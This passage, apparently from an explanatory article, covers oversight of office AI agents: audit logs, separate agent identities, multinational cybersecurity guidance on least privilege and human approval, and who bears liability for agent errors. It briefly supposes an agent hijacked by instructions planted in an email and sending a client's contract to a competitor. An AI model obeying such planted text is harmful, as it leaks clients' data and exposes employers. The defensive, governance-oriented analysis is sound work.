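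An employer can also learn more from the export than a user expects. According to Anthropic, the export always includes the paths of connected folders. If someone connects a folder called "Divorce" on a work laptop, the folder's name will appear in the company's logs even if text capture is off.

OpenAI's records of workspace agents are more detailed. They cover connector calls, changes to an agent's memory and every edit to its configuration, and include a trace of each run. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of events within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to catch a task that keeps sending wrong replies, but not to prevent the first.

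The 30-day limit in OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* matters because people may discover office mistakes after it has passed. If Harlow asks in March about an email from January, the company will have a log only if it saved its own copy.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Many of these gaps arise because the agent acts as the user. A company could instead give each agent its own identity, much as it gives a new employee an account. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of NIST, the US standards agency, argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system operating them. A service could then record that the user's agent sent an email, and an administrator could cut off the agent without locking out the user.

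There is also a good case for letting the agent inherit the user's identity. The company has already decided what each employee may open, and the service enforces those decisions. If an intern can't open the payroll folder, neither can an agent acting as the intern. With a separate identity, somebody has to create and maintain a second set of permissions. If several people share that agent, it may also show one of them data that only another should see, as with the workspace agents in Slack.

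| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the service can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts as the user | The user's, within the grant | The user, and perhaps the app | People may mistake the agent's actions for the user's |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's | The agent | It may open things for people who shouldn't see them |
| The agent acts for a named user | Only what both may do | Both | Services have to support it |

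The third arrangement seems best for an office assistant, because it keeps the user's limits and still identifies the agent. Anthropic also thinks the answer may be a blend of the other two. But identifying the agent would not prevent a bad action or make a hijacked agent's actions stand out in the log.

Some of the technology for limiting an agent's access already exists. NIST's post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets an app request permission for a specific action, such as sending one reply to Harlow, instead of a broad scope. Another extension ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Both work only if the service that holds the data supports them.

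NIST's project is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how existing standards could apply to agents, and listed calendar management as a possible test case. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

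NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and is accepting more on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI). The center plans to build a working example and write a voluntary practice guide. The first phase covers agents that companies manage themselves, so the guide may not help with a consumer product that an employee connects to a work account. Later work may cover agents for individuals.

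### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

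The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its current task needs. Its credentials should expire when the task is done, and the system should check permission at every request instead of once at the start. A typical email connector falls well short of this because it keeps its access between tasks.

The guidance says a person should approve any high-impact action, such as deleting important records, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should stop and ask when it is uncertain. The agencies also accept some automated review, and suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. But letting Auto mode send sensitive email without a person's approval would be hard to reconcile with their advice.

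One recommendation is to start an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, expand its access as it proves reliable, and reduce that access after failures. A company might first have an inbox assistant summarize email for a few volunteers, then let it write drafts, and later let it send replies to a short list of contacts.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most work mailboxes contain contracts, personal details or password-reset links, so following this literally would rule out the daily brief. A company that connects its staff's email is going further than the agencies advise. Some may reasonably decide the time saved is worth the risk, but they should make that choice deliberately.

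The guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much each safeguard helps. It also relies on human approval, which is a weak point because people approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The agencies' advice to limit permissions doesn't depend on that approval.

### Who bears the loss

If Claude sent Harlow's contract to one of Harlow's competitors, Harlow would probably make a claim against the user's employer first. Employers are generally responsible for harm their staff cause in the course of their work, and Harlow could not sue the AI agent, because it is not a legal person.

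In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a related question, the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning would fit an agent that an employer had approved for writing to clients.

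An employer may also be bound by a deal that its agent makes. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. If Claude accepts another party's price, the employer can't escape the contract just because an AI accepted it. The act doesn't specify whether an action is attributable to the user when the agent followed instructions in a stranger's email or ignored an instruction to wait.

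Recovering the money from the vendor may be difficult. Software contracts commonly disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what the vendor pays, often in proportion to recent fees. With a cap of 12 months' fees, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if the misdirected contract cost $50,000. Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms, and courts may not enforce every cap. A customer would probably have a stronger claim if the vendor's own security had failed, for example if the vendor had lost the customer's access tokens.

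New European product liability rules help individuals more than employers. They apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treat software as a product. A person could claim compensation if a defective agent destroyed family photos, but the rules exclude data used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough for a claim either, so the rules wouldn't cover the contract sent to Harlow's competitor.

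How employer and employee share responsibility for an agent's actions depends largely on local employment law and the company's rules. An employee who used an approved agent with its default settings is in a better position than one who secretly connected a work mailbox to a personal agent. A record that the employee approved an email might count against them, although the log may not show what the approval prompt displayed.

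None of these rules settles how to divide a loss that several parties helped cause. An attacker may have written the planted email, the vendor may have made Auto mode the default, the administrator may have left it on, and the user may not have checked the result. The attacker is the most to blame but usually the hardest to find. It is unclear how a court would divide responsibility among the other three, and the answer may vary by country.

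Companies can at least assign responsibility internally before an incident. The six agencies tell them to define legal accountability and name who owns the risk. OpenAI advises administrators to set out, before many people use an agent, how they will review, approve and reverse its changes. Such a policy can settle who at the company must act and who pays internally, but it does not limit what Harlow can claim.
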